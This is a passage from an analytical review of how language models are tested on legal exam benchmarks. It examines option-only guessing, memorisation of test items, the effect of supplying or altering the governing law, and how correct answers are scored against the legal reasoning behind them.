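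Someone who knows no Ukrainian law could also guess the answer from the wording of the options and get the same mark as the lawyer. Options (c) and (d) are nearly identical, which suggests that the examiner made one by altering the other, and "small everyday transactions" sounds more like a defined category than "various everyday transactions".

### A flawed question or knowledge of the law?

*Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates on Items of Varying Difficulty* distinguishes two ways that human test-takers guess. Informed guessing uses partial knowledge, while cued guessing uses test-taking tricks. Cued guessing could be more successful on easy questions, but informed guessing had a growing advantage as questions became harder.

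Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for the same difference in models by reading the reasoning the models wrote when they saw only the options. They sorted 180 samples of this reasoning, all on school science questions. Some relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options or guessed the question. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

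Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that option-only success is not always a flaw, because it can depend on the knowledge a question is meant to test. The main weakness of this evidence is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The written reasoning passed several checks, such as mentioning planted cues, but the researchers still treat it only as soft evidence.

The Ukrainian results partly fit this view. Models that knew more law, judged by their accuracy on complete questions, tended to have higher option-only accuracy. The correlation across 11 models was 0.81, with the two accuracies measured on different questions. But the two strongest models account for much of that correlation, and stronger models may also be better at spotting how examiners write distractors.

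A model that recognises *dribni* as the statutory term deserves some credit on a test of legal knowledge but none on a test of rule application, because it cannot have applied the law to facts it hasn't seen. If a model can answer a question from the options alone, a correct answer to the complete question is therefore weak evidence of rule application, even if the model used real knowledge of the law to choose the correct option.

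The model may still have used the question when it had one. On a sample of the filtered Ukrainian questions, GPT-5.6's accuracy rose from 52% to 96% when Ovcharov restored the stems. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, tried to measure the influence of the options while the question is present. They took the two options a model rated highest and split the difference between their scores into two parts:

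total difference = Δ(options) + Δ(question)

Δ(options) is the difference that remains when the question is blank, and Δ(question) is what the question adds. A decision counts as driven by the options if Δ(options) is larger than Δ(question). By this measure, when the prompt listed the options, they drove roughly 20% to 40% of decisions by a range of open models on three general benchmarks.

But their measure can understate how much a model uses the question. Suppose the options favour the first answer by 3 units and the question adds 2 more. The measure counts the decision as driven by the options, even though the question favours the same answer.

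*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, prompts a model to answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. A second model checks whether the guess matches the original, or is at least close enough that someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. This method would be useful for law. On the Ukrainian bank, it could help separate questions that a model reconstructed from those where it only recognised familiar wording.

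### One question bank and no human baseline

The Ukrainian figures cover only one country's judicial exam, and one model, Haiku, determined which questions the others received. The checks on prompts and position used 400 questions and only three models. The main totals seem stable, though. When Ovcharov repeated the test on the two Claude models through a different service, their answers changed on about one question in 15, but neither total moved by more than 0.2 points.

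The results do not hold for every legal exam. Ovcharov ran the same test on 1,655 four-option questions from LEXam, the Swiss benchmark, where every option refers to statements in the stem. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the stem, slightly below chance. This is also good evidence that the method does not produce above-chance scores when the options have no legal content.

The most important missing figure is the score lawyers would get from the options alone, which Ovcharov did not test. If Ukrainian lawyers also got 38% or more, Haiku's result would reflect how examiners write questions rather than anything peculiar to language models.

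WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge* shows what such a baseline could look like. Twelve technology students answered AI-written questions on nursing or primary education, subjects most of them said they knew little about. Each question had three options, and half the questions had no stem. The students got 67.1% right overall, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and removing the stem made little difference. The sample was tiny, but people can evidently also find the correct answer from badly written options.

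For the Ukrainian bank, it would be most useful to test lawyers and people without legal training on the same options. If only the lawyers beat chance, they would be using legal knowledge. If both groups did equally well, the wording of the options would be giving the answers away to anyone who reads carefully.

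## Testing whether the model remembers the item

A model that answers the BusinessMart question correctly may have seen that exact question in training and remembered that the answer is California. It may instead remember the name and year of *Hertz* and what the Supreme Court held. Or it may have learned the rule that a company's principal place of business is where its top officers run it, without being able to name a case. Only remembering the question is contamination in the strict sense, because remembering the case or the rule is legal knowledge.

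According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a model's score can rise because its training text included the exact item, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, or a later discussion of the benchmark. In law, the source document is usually a statute, a judgment or a textbook. A legal model should have read these, so a good test for contamination has to detect memory of the question without penalising memory of the law.

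### Ways to probe for a remembered item

Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, so researchers have to look for signs of recall in the models' answers. The simplest test is to reword a question without changing its meaning or correct answer and see whether accuracy falls. For questions built from real cases, researchers can also replace the names and citations with invented ones. That should stop a model from relying on a memorized link between a case name and an answer.

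Another test is to hide part of an item and ask the model for the exact words, as Ovcharov did with wrong options from the Ukrainian bank. Hiding a word in the question gives much weaker evidence that the model remembers the item, since anyone who knows some criminal law can complete "proof beyond a reasonable ____".

Researchers can also ask a model to pick the original item from among altered versions, a method from *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023). Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used it on SARA, a set of tax-law problems. They first showed each model four slightly altered versions of a problem and a "none of the above" option, to find which positions the model rarely picked. They then put the original in one of those positions. If a model picks the third position 10% of the time when every version is altered, and 55% of the time when the original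 is there, its recognition score is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.5.

The lowest estimate for each model ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Memory may not fully explain these results, because an original item can read more naturally than a version in which another model has replaced words.

Another check is to compare scores on exam papers published before and after a model's training, since a model that had memorised the older papers should do better on them. On *TW-LegalBench*, GPT-4o scored 65.7% on questions from 2020 and 66.1% on questions from 2024, and the other models' scores were similarly flat. This is evidence against large-scale memorisation of the Taiwanese exams, provided the papers were equally hard. But the check can miss contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) cites work in which scores on questions that a language model had written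 or rewritten did not fall after the training cutoff, despite exposure.

### CaseHOLD and its missing holdings

Most of the direct evidence on memory in legal tests comes from CaseHOLD, the American fill-in-the-blank benchmark. When American judges cite a case, they often add a short summary in brackets, such as "(holding that …)". Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, collected these summaries from published opinions and blanked them out to make 53,137 questions. The model reads the passage before the gap, 136 words on average, and picks the missing holding from five options. The four wrong options are real holdings from other citations, which software chose because their wording resembles the correct answer. A law student scored 94% on a pilot version.

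One passage concerns restaurants that used the name Del Monico's without permission and were likely to confuse consumers. It then cites *CommScope, Inc. of N.C. v. CommScope (U.S.A.) International Group Co.* The correct answer says that the plaintiff had a claim because the defendant had deliberately registered a company name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's trademark. The wrong answers concern a broken promise to buy insurance, interference with business, inducing someone to break a contract, and a claim brought in an individual capacity. A reader who has never heard of *CommScope* can choose correctly because only one option is about confusing names.

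The *CommScope* question doesn't require the model to relate the citation to its holding, although Chen and colleagues describe CaseHOLD as a task that does. Zheng and colleagues did intend the benchmark to test both knowledge of cases and their holdings and the ability to see which holding supports the argument in the passage. They acknowledged that a model might rely on a single keyword, such as the case name, and asked later researchers to separate the two.

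CaseHOLD also makes it hard to tell whether a model remembers the item or remembers the law. The original opinion is public and contains the correct answer where the question has a gap. A model trained on that opinion has in effect seen the question with its answer, even if it was never trained on the benchmark. CaseHOLD also has no dates, as *LexGLUE* (2021) notes, so researchers can't compare results on opinions from before and after a model's training.

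To control for remembered questions, Zheng and colleagues trained their own model on 90% of their collection of opinions and made the questions from the other 10%. The model's F1 score was 0.695, compared with 0.623 for a general model with the same amount of training. The gain is unlikely to come from remembered questions, but it could still come from remembered cases, since many opinions cite the same precedents and summarise them in similar words.

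### Replacing the citations with fictitious ones

In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) responded to the request to separate case names from context. He had GPT-4o-mini replace the case names, reporters, page numbers and years in the passages with plausible but fictitious ones, while preserving the legal discussion. For example, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide*, and *Ellenburg* became *Johnson*. The median passage changed by 91 characters, roughly 10% of its length.

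GPT-4o's macro F1 score, which averages F1 over the five answer letters, fell from 0.744 to 0.728. It gave the same answer as before on 88% of the questions. These two figures put a limit on how much the names mattered. Macro F1 is very close to accuracy on this benchmark, so the number of questions that went from right to wrong exceeded the number that went from wrong to right by about 1.6% of the total. Only 12% of the answers changed at all. At most about 7% can therefore have gone from right to wrong, because

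(12 + 1.6) / 2 = 6.8

Even that 7% includes passages that the rewriting may have damaged. Arvin says his result is not conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that most of GPT-4o's score came from recognising case names.

His argument that the rewriting made the passages new to the model is weaker. He reasons that models are sensitive to tiny changes in a prompt, so a 10% change should be enough. But the other 90% stayed the same, including whole sentences of legal argument, and so did the five options. A model that had memorised the original could still recognise the rewritten version.

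### With the citation removed, and with only the citation

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with ten newer or comparable models and added two more versions of each question. One omitted the citation of the case whose holding was missing, and the other contained only that citation and the five options. He also checked the rewritten passages automatically and kept 406 of 500. These are the accuracies of the six models that generate text.

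| Model | Original | Fictitious names | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 77.6 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They scored between 41.7% and 71.2% when given only the citation, and removing the citation lowered their scores by at most 2.9 points.

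Gemini answered 74.4% of the questions correctly from the citation alone. Guessing would score 20%, so Gemini seems able to recall what a great many of these cases held. Yet when Demir removed the citation and left the passage, its score fell by only 5.2 points, or 21 questions, to 83.5%. The two results are compatible because many questions can be answered from either the citation or the passage. The 74.4% and 83.5% scores add up to 157.9%, so Gemini must have answered at least 57.9% of the questions correctly both ways. On those questions, removing one source does no harm because the other is enough.

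Memory would help most on questions that Gemini can't answer from the passage alone. Without the citation, Gemini got 16.5% of the questions wrong, and restoring it cut the error rate by a net 5.2 percentage points, or about a third. If Gemini remembered the cases in those questions as well as the rest and relied on that memory, restoring the citation should have corrected more of the errors. The cases may be obscure, or Gemini may follow the passage when it has one.

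The citation-only scores probably overstate what the models remember. A case name can be a clue, because a dispute between two companies called CommScope is likely to be about a trademark, and a case that begins *United States v.* is often a criminal prosecution. The options may also help. The software picked distractors that resemble the key, so the key may have more in common with the other options than any distractor does. Demir does not report the models' scores with the options but no citation, which are needed in place of the 20%.

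Another of his experiments suggests that models often choose whichever holding fits the passage best. He replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions in the full test set, and added a "none of these" option to every question. A model that checked the altered options against its memory of the case should have chosen "none". Gemini picked a wrong holding instead 37.8% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 85.6%. Models may avoid "none" for other reasons, but these results suggest that they often don't firmly remember the cases.

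So the high scores on CaseHOLD probably depend mostly on the passage, but that does not make them evidence that the models apply legal rules. In another question, which all eight of Arvin's models got right, the passage discusses the Coast Guard searching ships, and only one option mentions the high seas. A model can match the two by reading carefully, using very little law.

### A 20-point fall on MMLU law questions

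*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports a far larger effect of rewording. Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, including about 17 from professional law, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described the key people or things by some property or event instead of naming them. Six models answered all three versions. Their average accuracy on law fell from 0.635 on the originals to 0.437 on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that performance on these questions substantially reflects familiarity with their phrasing.

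Indirect reference can also make a question harder. If the new version of a question replaces *Hertz* with "the decision about where a car-rental company had its headquarters", a test-taker has to identify the case before answering, and someone who knows the rule may fail at that step. Describing a legal term instead of naming it causes the same difficulty. "Consideration" has an exact meaning in contract law, and a description of it can easily leave something out or suggest a different doctrine.

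Reddy M and Karmakar do not report checking whether the new versions were as hard as the originals or whether their answer keys were still correct. With about 17 questions, a drop of 0.198 is three to four questions per model, so a few bad rewrites could account for much of it. They also don't give a law score for the plain paraphrases, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the indirect wording. Across all six subjects, the average scores were 0.615 on the originals, 0.564 on the paraphrases and 0.545 on the indirect versions.

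Even the size of the drop is uncertain. The original scores average 0.660 by subject but 0.615 by model, though both averages should cover the same answers. The indirect scores average 0.545 either way. The original scores for some subjects or models are therefore wrong, and the drop in law may be smaller than it looks.

Some evidence supports their view. Accuracy on history questions, which are full of names and events, fell by only 0.021, so indirect wording does not always make a question much harder. They also argue that the subjects with the largest drops were the ones whose questions appeared most often online. This argument is unconvincing for law. They searched for nine questions per subject, and professional law is not among the 15 subjects they list as having the most matches, the lowest of which had a rate of 22.2%. To link law with contamination, they cite the rate for accounting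 and the 12.7% rate for law's broader category, which is below the overall rate of 13.8%.

They also used hidden-text probes, which flagged 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions as memorised by the average model. A question counted if the model supplied one missing word from the stem or at least half the words of a missing wrong option. Their baseline for the missing word is the chance of drawing it at random from the vocabulary, which is practically zero. A fairer baseline would be the success rate on newly written questions, where a model can use context and general knowledge but can't remember the item. On average, the models reproduced a missing wrong option exactly 14.2% of the time. That is better evidence of exposure, though some wrong options are easy to guess from the others.

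GPT-4o was the only model that did not do worse on the indirect versions, and it gained 0.089 on the paraphrases. It had written both sets of rewordings, so it may have found its own wording easier.

### What a small drop under paraphrase can rule out

Models often do worse on reworded questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models scored lower on paraphrased MMLU questions than on the originals, five stayed within the usual range, and one improved. The lower scores could mean that the models remember the originals or that the paraphrases are clumsy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that rewording can change accuracy in either direction and concludes that some apparent signs of contamination may reflect sensitivity to wording.

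When accuracy hardly changes, the result is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the model did not need the exact words, names or citations that the researchers changed. If the model had memorized only which answer letter went with a string of text, its score should have fallen sharply.

The model may still remember the question by its meaning. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that models trained on reworded MMLU questions could match GPT-4's score on the original ones. Because their learning carried over from one wording to another, a paraphrase test might well have failed to detect the contamination.

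The tax problems show the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the originals more often than any other model, but its accuracy on the 172 cases that needed no arithmetic fell only from 92% to 89% after they were paraphrased. GPT-5.2's rose from 86% to 92%. On a separate group of numerical cases, the strongest models' accuracy fell by over ten points when Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the figures, which can change the correct answer.

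A small drop also doesn't show whether the model used cues in the options if the researchers reworded only the stem. It can't distinguish recall of doctrine from rule application either, because a model that has memorized the *Hertz* rule will reproduce it however someone phrases the question.

Training on similar questions can help a model answer questions it has never seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training. Reworded copies raised accuracy as much as exact ones. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, but the one they paired with MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that it might not have shown a gain.

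None of their benchmarks covered law, but bar questions could well show the same effect, because preparation courses have produced so many of them. A model trained on those could do well on a bar question, and on any paraphrase of it, without having seen either. Human candidates also practise on old questions, but a model's gain from them might not extend to other kinds of question.

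## Supplying or changing the law to separate knowledge from application

To test a model's knowledge of a legal rule separately from its ability to apply it, researchers ask the same question with and without the governing law in the prompt. If the model scores higher with the law, it had lost those marks because it lacked the knowledge. The remaining errors mostly come from misreading or misapplying the law.

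Researchers can also change the law. In the BusinessMart example, suppose the prompt contains an invented rule that puts a company's principal place of business in the state where it sells most of its goods. The correct answer then changes from California to Texas. A model that applies the invented rule will answer Texas, while one that answers from memory will still answer California. Adding a passage on an unrelated subject, such as wills, serves as a control because it shows whether extra text alone affects the score.

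The numbers in this table are invented. Two models answer 100 four-option questions under each condition. With the altered law, an answer counts as correct if it follows from the altered rule.

| Invented model | No law | Irrelevant law | Governing law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 59 | 65 | 25 |

The two models would score the same on an ordinary exam. But most of model A's 40 errors came from missing legal knowledge, and it can apply almost any rule it is given. Model B still gets 35 questions wrong when given the law. When the rule changes, it does no better than guessing, so it probably answers from memory even when given the text.

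Model A's gain of 35 correct answers is a net figure. A may have corrected 38 answers and gotten three questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, which only a question-by-question comparison would show. The gain also understates how much of the law A didn't know, because some of its original 60 correct answers were lucky guesses.

To compare models that start from different scores, one can calculate the share of errors that the law removes. If *a* is accuracy without the law and *b* is accuracy with it, the share is

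(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

This gives 88% for model A and 13% for model B. Correcting both scores for guessing leaves the share unchanged, because the correction divides its numerator and denominator by the same number.

### Bar exam questions with the law attached

*Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) tested models on 283 five-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 Korean bar exams, with and without the court decisions that experts had cited in their solutions. There were about four decisions per question.

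*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) does the same for 3,010 American bar questions, some from old exams and some from a workbook by the exam-preparation company Barbri. Each question has one "gold passage", a short text containing the relevant law. The benchmark also pairs 6,853 yes/no questions on housing law with the state statutes that answer them.

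| Test | Model | Without the law | With the law | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean bar | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 | 68% |
| Korean bar | GPT-5 | 53.9 | 84.2 | 66% |
| Korean bar | GPT-4o-mini | 29.9 | 46.4 | 24% |
| American bar | Llama 3 70B | 52.2 | 68.8 | 35% |
| American bar | GPT-4o-mini | 49.7 | 62.8 | 26% |
| American housing law | GPT-4o-mini | 48.2 | 78.0 | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 apparently made about two thirds of their errors on the Korean exam because they lacked knowledge of the precedents. Their scores when they are not given the law therefore understate how well they can apply it.

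Supplying the law removed only about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's errors on each bar exam, but more than half of its errors on housing law. Many housing questions ask little more than what a statute contains, such as whether a landlord must tell tenants how to fix a breach. GPT-4o-mini could often find such an answer in a text, but had more trouble applying a rule to the facts of a bar exam question.

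Supplying the law can also change which model scores higher. A.X 4.0, a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, scored 49.1% on the Korean exam without precedents, against 40.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B Instruct. With precedents, Qwen scored 74.2% and A.X 71.3%. Oh and colleagues also found that small models trained to reason scored about six points lower than large general-purpose models when neither group had the precedents, but about the same when both did.

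Some of the remaining errors have causes other than a failure to apply the law. The Korean precedents averaged about 18,000 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word), so a model could easily overlook the sentence that mattered. A question might also depend on a statute the precedents do not quote. In the American study, the Llama models had to choose a letter without writing their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores in both conditions.

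### Passages that give away the answer

A supplied passage can include the reasoning that the model is supposed to do itself. In one of the American questions, a private school fires a history teacher for criticising its uniforms, and he sues, claiming a violation of his constitutional rights. The school receives state grants, free textbooks and a tax exemption. The gold passage states that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not cover purely private conduct unless the private party performs an exclusively public function or the state is significantly involved. It also states that education is not an exclusively public function, and that the school's licence and state funds do not amount to significant state involvement in its staffing.

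Those last points apply the rule to the facts, so the model only has to find the option that agrees with them. The passage came from Barbri's answer key, as did those for all 1,815 Barbri questions, which make up 60% of the set. For the other questions, a law student looked for a general statement of the rule in a court decision. She could see the correct answer while she searched, so she had already decided which rule mattered.

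Zheng and colleagues measured how much wording the passages share with the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.14, compared with 0.25 on Natural Questions, a general benchmark in which the answer is a phrase from the passage. A model could therefore seldom answer correctly by copying from the passage. But the Barbri passage on the teacher reveals the reasoning in different words, which a measure of shared vocabulary would not detect.

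The Korean precedents are judgments, and Oh and colleagues stress that they are "not answer labels". But some options only state a legal rule. One example is that a court violates the principle of no punishment without indictment if it orders confiscation on the basis of crimes unrelated to the charges. A judgment containing that holding would settle the option without any application to facts. Oh and colleagues also tested essay questions, which have no options to match. With the precedents, Gemini 2.5 Pro regained only 36% of the marks it had lost on the essays, compared with 68% on the multiple-choice questions. The essay questions and their marking scheme are different, so matching options to precedents may explain only part of that gap.

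When the supplied legal passages give away answers, a model's score overstates its ability to apply the law. This also makes its remaining errors more serious. GPT-4o-mini still got 37% of the American questions wrong, although many of the passages it was given already contained an analysis of the facts.

Supplying the law is less likely to give away the answer when a question needs several provisions. For *KoBLEX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote open questions on Korean law and discarded any that GPT-4o judged answerable from only some of the supplied provisions. In one they kept, B forges an official certificate and A uses it to apply for a job. Article 225 of the Criminal Act punishes forgery with up to ten years in prison. Article 229 gives anyone who uses a forged document the same penalty as the forger, without stating the number of years, so the model needs both articles to find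 A's penalty. The check would be more useful if it included a version with no provisions, which would show whether a model already knew the answer.

### New figures in the tax rules

The tax problems in SARA include the statutes in the prompt, so a model does not need to remember tax law. Kordjamshidi and colleagues made new versions by changing the figures in the cases by up to 30%, changing the figures in the statutes, or both. A program containing a formal version of the rules calculated the new answers. Some problems ask whether a claim is true, for example that a person owes a given amount, and others ask for the amount of tax. These are the percentages of correct answers on claims that require arithmetic and on amounts.

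| Model | Claims: original | New case | New rules | Both new | Amounts: original | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 10 | 15 |

Every version includes the statutes, so missing knowledge of the law cannot explain the drops. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that familiarity with SARA had inflated the original scores. Consistent with this, GPT-4o, which recognised the original problems least often, did not do worse on the new claims.

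Part of the drop may instead come from the false claims in the new cases, which the researchers made by moving the correct tax up or down by only 1% to 5%. To reject such a claim, a model must calculate almost exactly. If the original false claims were further from the truth, they were easier to reject. The problems that ask for an amount are a fairer comparison because they require an exact answer in every version. On those, GPT-5 dropped by 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 8, which could be partly chance with only about 100 problems. However, the closer false claims can't explain why GPT-5 dropped by 13 points on the version with new rules, because that version kept the original claims.

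GPT-4o judged 80% of the true/false claims correctly but calculated the right tax in only 10% of the problems that asked for an amount. The two sets contain different cases, and some claims need less calculation than a full tax bill. Even so, a reader could not tell from the true/false score how rarely the model calculated the tax correctly.

A second experiment separated reading from application. The models translated each case into the programming language Prolog, and a program then applied hand-coded statutes. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original amounts rose from 10% to 82%. It had evidently extracted most of the facts correctly but made errors in applying the rules or doing the sums. GPT-5 scored 95% on the arithmetical claims in all four versions. But on claims that needed no arithmetic, the models usually did better by answering directly. GPT-5 got 90% of those right directly and 81%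 through Prolog, so translation introduces errors too.

### Altered documents that a model should distrust

Molfetta and colleagues altered legal documents to test whether a model would reject a misleading text. They used a model to write 1,127 four-option questions about how European Union legal acts affect one another, such as whether a later act repeals, corrects or extends an earlier one. They asked each question with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents that a model had subtly altered using a separate set of prompts.

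The alterations changed dates, the scope of a rule or the relation between provisions, or added distracting material. They were meant to lead the reader to a wrong option without stating it. The answer key was still based on the real law, and the prompt allowed models to ignore context that seemed misleading.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
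| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

Three of these models scored below the 25% expected from guessing with the altered documents. The score of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 62.6% to 13.4%, so it must have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 49% of the questions. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% with correct documents and 35.7% when only a fifth of the text was altered.

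Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations, meaning too much trust in a text that looks authoritative, and find that it tends to be worse in larger models. In their test, a model loses the mark for following a changed EU regulation, but in the tax study it gains the mark for much the same behaviour, following a changed tax rule. When nothing in a regulation looks wrong, a model can reject it only by trusting its memory over the text. A lawyer with a corrupted copy of an unfamiliar regulation might well make the same mistake.

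The low scores are therefore compatible with good rule application. GPT-OSS 120B gained 30 points with the correct documents and lost 49 with the altered ones, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 21 and lost 15. Llama may seem more resistant because it makes less use of either kind of document. To tell whether the low scores reflect rule application or confusion, one would need to know how often each model chose the option that the altered text supported. A model that applied the altered text carefully would choose that option nearly every time, while a confused model would spread its errors across all the wrong options.

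Either way, the danger is practical, because a legal search tool can return a repealed or badly copied provision. It is unclear whether the problem is specific to law. On MedQA, a test of medical questions, GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8% with altered context, but Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 86.9% without context to 18.8%.

### Noticing that some of the law is missing

A test that supplies the law usually supplies all of it, but a lawyer often has one relevant article and must realise that another is needed. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests this skill with 279 questions based on Korean legal-aid consultations. The model receives a client's problem and one or more statutory provisions, then chooses which provision to consult next from four options, one of which is always that no further law is needed.

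In one question, a retired worker has not received his retirement pay and his former employer has gone bankrupt. He asks whether he must claim through the bankruptcy proceedings or can demand payment at any time as an "estate claim". The prompt supplies Article 475 of the bankruptcy statute, under which the debtor's estate pays such claims at any time, and the model must choose what further law is needed. The correct answer is Article 473, which defines which debts count as estate claims. The wrong options are an article on paying departing workers within 14 days, an article on commission merchants, and the option that no further law is needed.

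The supplied law is sufficient to answer 49 questions and partly answers another 107. In the other 123, it is a provision that courts cite in related cases but that does not answer the client's question. GPT-5's minimal, low and high settings control how much it reasons before it answers.

| Model | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
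| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3 | 65.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 32.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 87.8 | 65.4 | 71.5 |

When GPT-5 was given only part of the relevant law, it did worse when it reasoned more. Jung and colleagues suggest that it filled the gap from memory and stopped too early. They expected unrelated Chinese legal text to make the model rely less on memory. In support of their explanation, inserting such text raised its accuracy on partial law by up to 4.4%, while random characters made almost no difference.

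A simpler explanation also fits the table. "No further law is needed" is the right answer to every sufficient question and the wrong answer to all the others, so a model that becomes more inclined to choose it will gain in the first column and may lose in the other two. With more reasoning, GPT-5 gained 9 points on sufficient law and lost 7 on partial law, while its overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.2% to 75.4%. The instruct version of Qwen has the opposite tendency and requests unnecessary law two thirds of the time. A model that has memorized Article 473 could also reasonably answer that no further law is needed.

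The 279 questions come from only 22 consultations, so a few unusual problems could account for much of the result. Still, GPT-5 failed to pick the missing provision in about a third of the partial cases. Researchers who accidentally leave out part of the law cannot rely on a model to detect the omission, and may mistake the resulting errors for poor application.

Jung and colleagues also wrote 100 questions about laws that had changed. Each describes a judgment and a later change in the law, such as a court striking down the criminal ban on abortion, and asks when the act and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach a similar judgment. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 49.3% right when the old law governed and 76.7% right when the new law did. The prompt describes the change, so the difficulty is working out which version of the law applies.

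### Is it artificial to separate knowledge from application?

Legal work requires both knowing the law and applying it. Lawyers must know some law to recognise what to look up, and looking it up helps little if they cannot apply it. *CLaw* makes this case with separate tests of recall and case reasoning.

Its recall test draws on 64,849 entries from 306 Chinese statutes, including past versions. Models had to recite a provision when given its number, or give the number when shown the text. Its reasoning test uses 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court published as guidance for other courts. Models received the facts and the disputed issue, but not the law, and wrote an analysis.

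The correlation between the models' reasoning scores and their recall was 0.61 when recall meant identifying the right article, and 0.70 when it meant identifying the right paragraph as well. Squaring these gives shared variation of 37% and 49%. With only ten models, the first correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Part of the correlation also arises because the judge's rubric for the case analyses included the accuracy of their legal knowledge.

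Doubao-1.5-Pro was the exception to this link. It identified the most articles, 58.8%, but came seventh on the cases with 71.5 out of 100. Qwen-2.5-Max identified only 24.1% of the articles but scored 76.8 on the cases. The two language models that served as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also took the top two places, so the exact ranking may be somewhat unreliable. Both judges produced the same order, so Doubao's low place does not depend on which one judged.

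Zheng and colleagues point out that working out which law is relevant is itself a reasoning skill, distinct from applying the law to new facts. Giving a model the correct passage removes the need for that skill, which is a good reason not to treat the resulting score as a measure of legal ability. *Developing a Pragmatic Benchmark for Assessing Korean Legal Language Understanding* (2024) had already tested models on Korean bar questions with statutes and precedents from a search system. According to Oh and colleagues, the gain was negligible, which is why they attached the right precedents themselves.

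Despite this objection, the separation is still useful, because someone who wants to improve a legal assistant needs to know whether to give it better sources or a better model, and a combined score does not show which. On the American bar questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 49.7% correctly on its own, 50.2% with a passage from a search system, and 62.8% with the gold passage. The search system had ranked the gold passage first for only about 3% of the questions. Better search could therefore have raised this model's score by up to about 13 points, and the remaining 37% of the questions would have needed a model that made better use of what it read.

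## Checking whether a correct answer rests on the right law

Researchers can also leave the law out of the prompt and check which law the model cites when it explains its answer. An ordinary closed test gives full marks for the right option even if the model supports it with the wrong statute, although a supervising lawyer would not give that answer full marks.

Scoring the answer and the authority together gives four possible results. In the BusinessMart example, the answer is California and the authority is *Hertz*.

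| | Cites *Hertz* | Does not cite *Hertz* |
|---|---|---|
| Answers California | Applied the rule, or remembered both | Guessed, eliminated options, or knew the rule but not the case |
| Answers Texas | Found the rule but misapplied it or misread the facts | Probably did not know the rule |

An accuracy score counts the top row and ignores the difference between the columns.

Thai bar examiners grade written answers on a single scale for both the result and the reasoning. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses this scale to grade models on Thai court cases. An answer with the correct result but unusable reasoning gets at most 1 point out of 10, while one with the wrong result but good reasoning gets 2 to 4.

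### 238 Taiwanese bar questions

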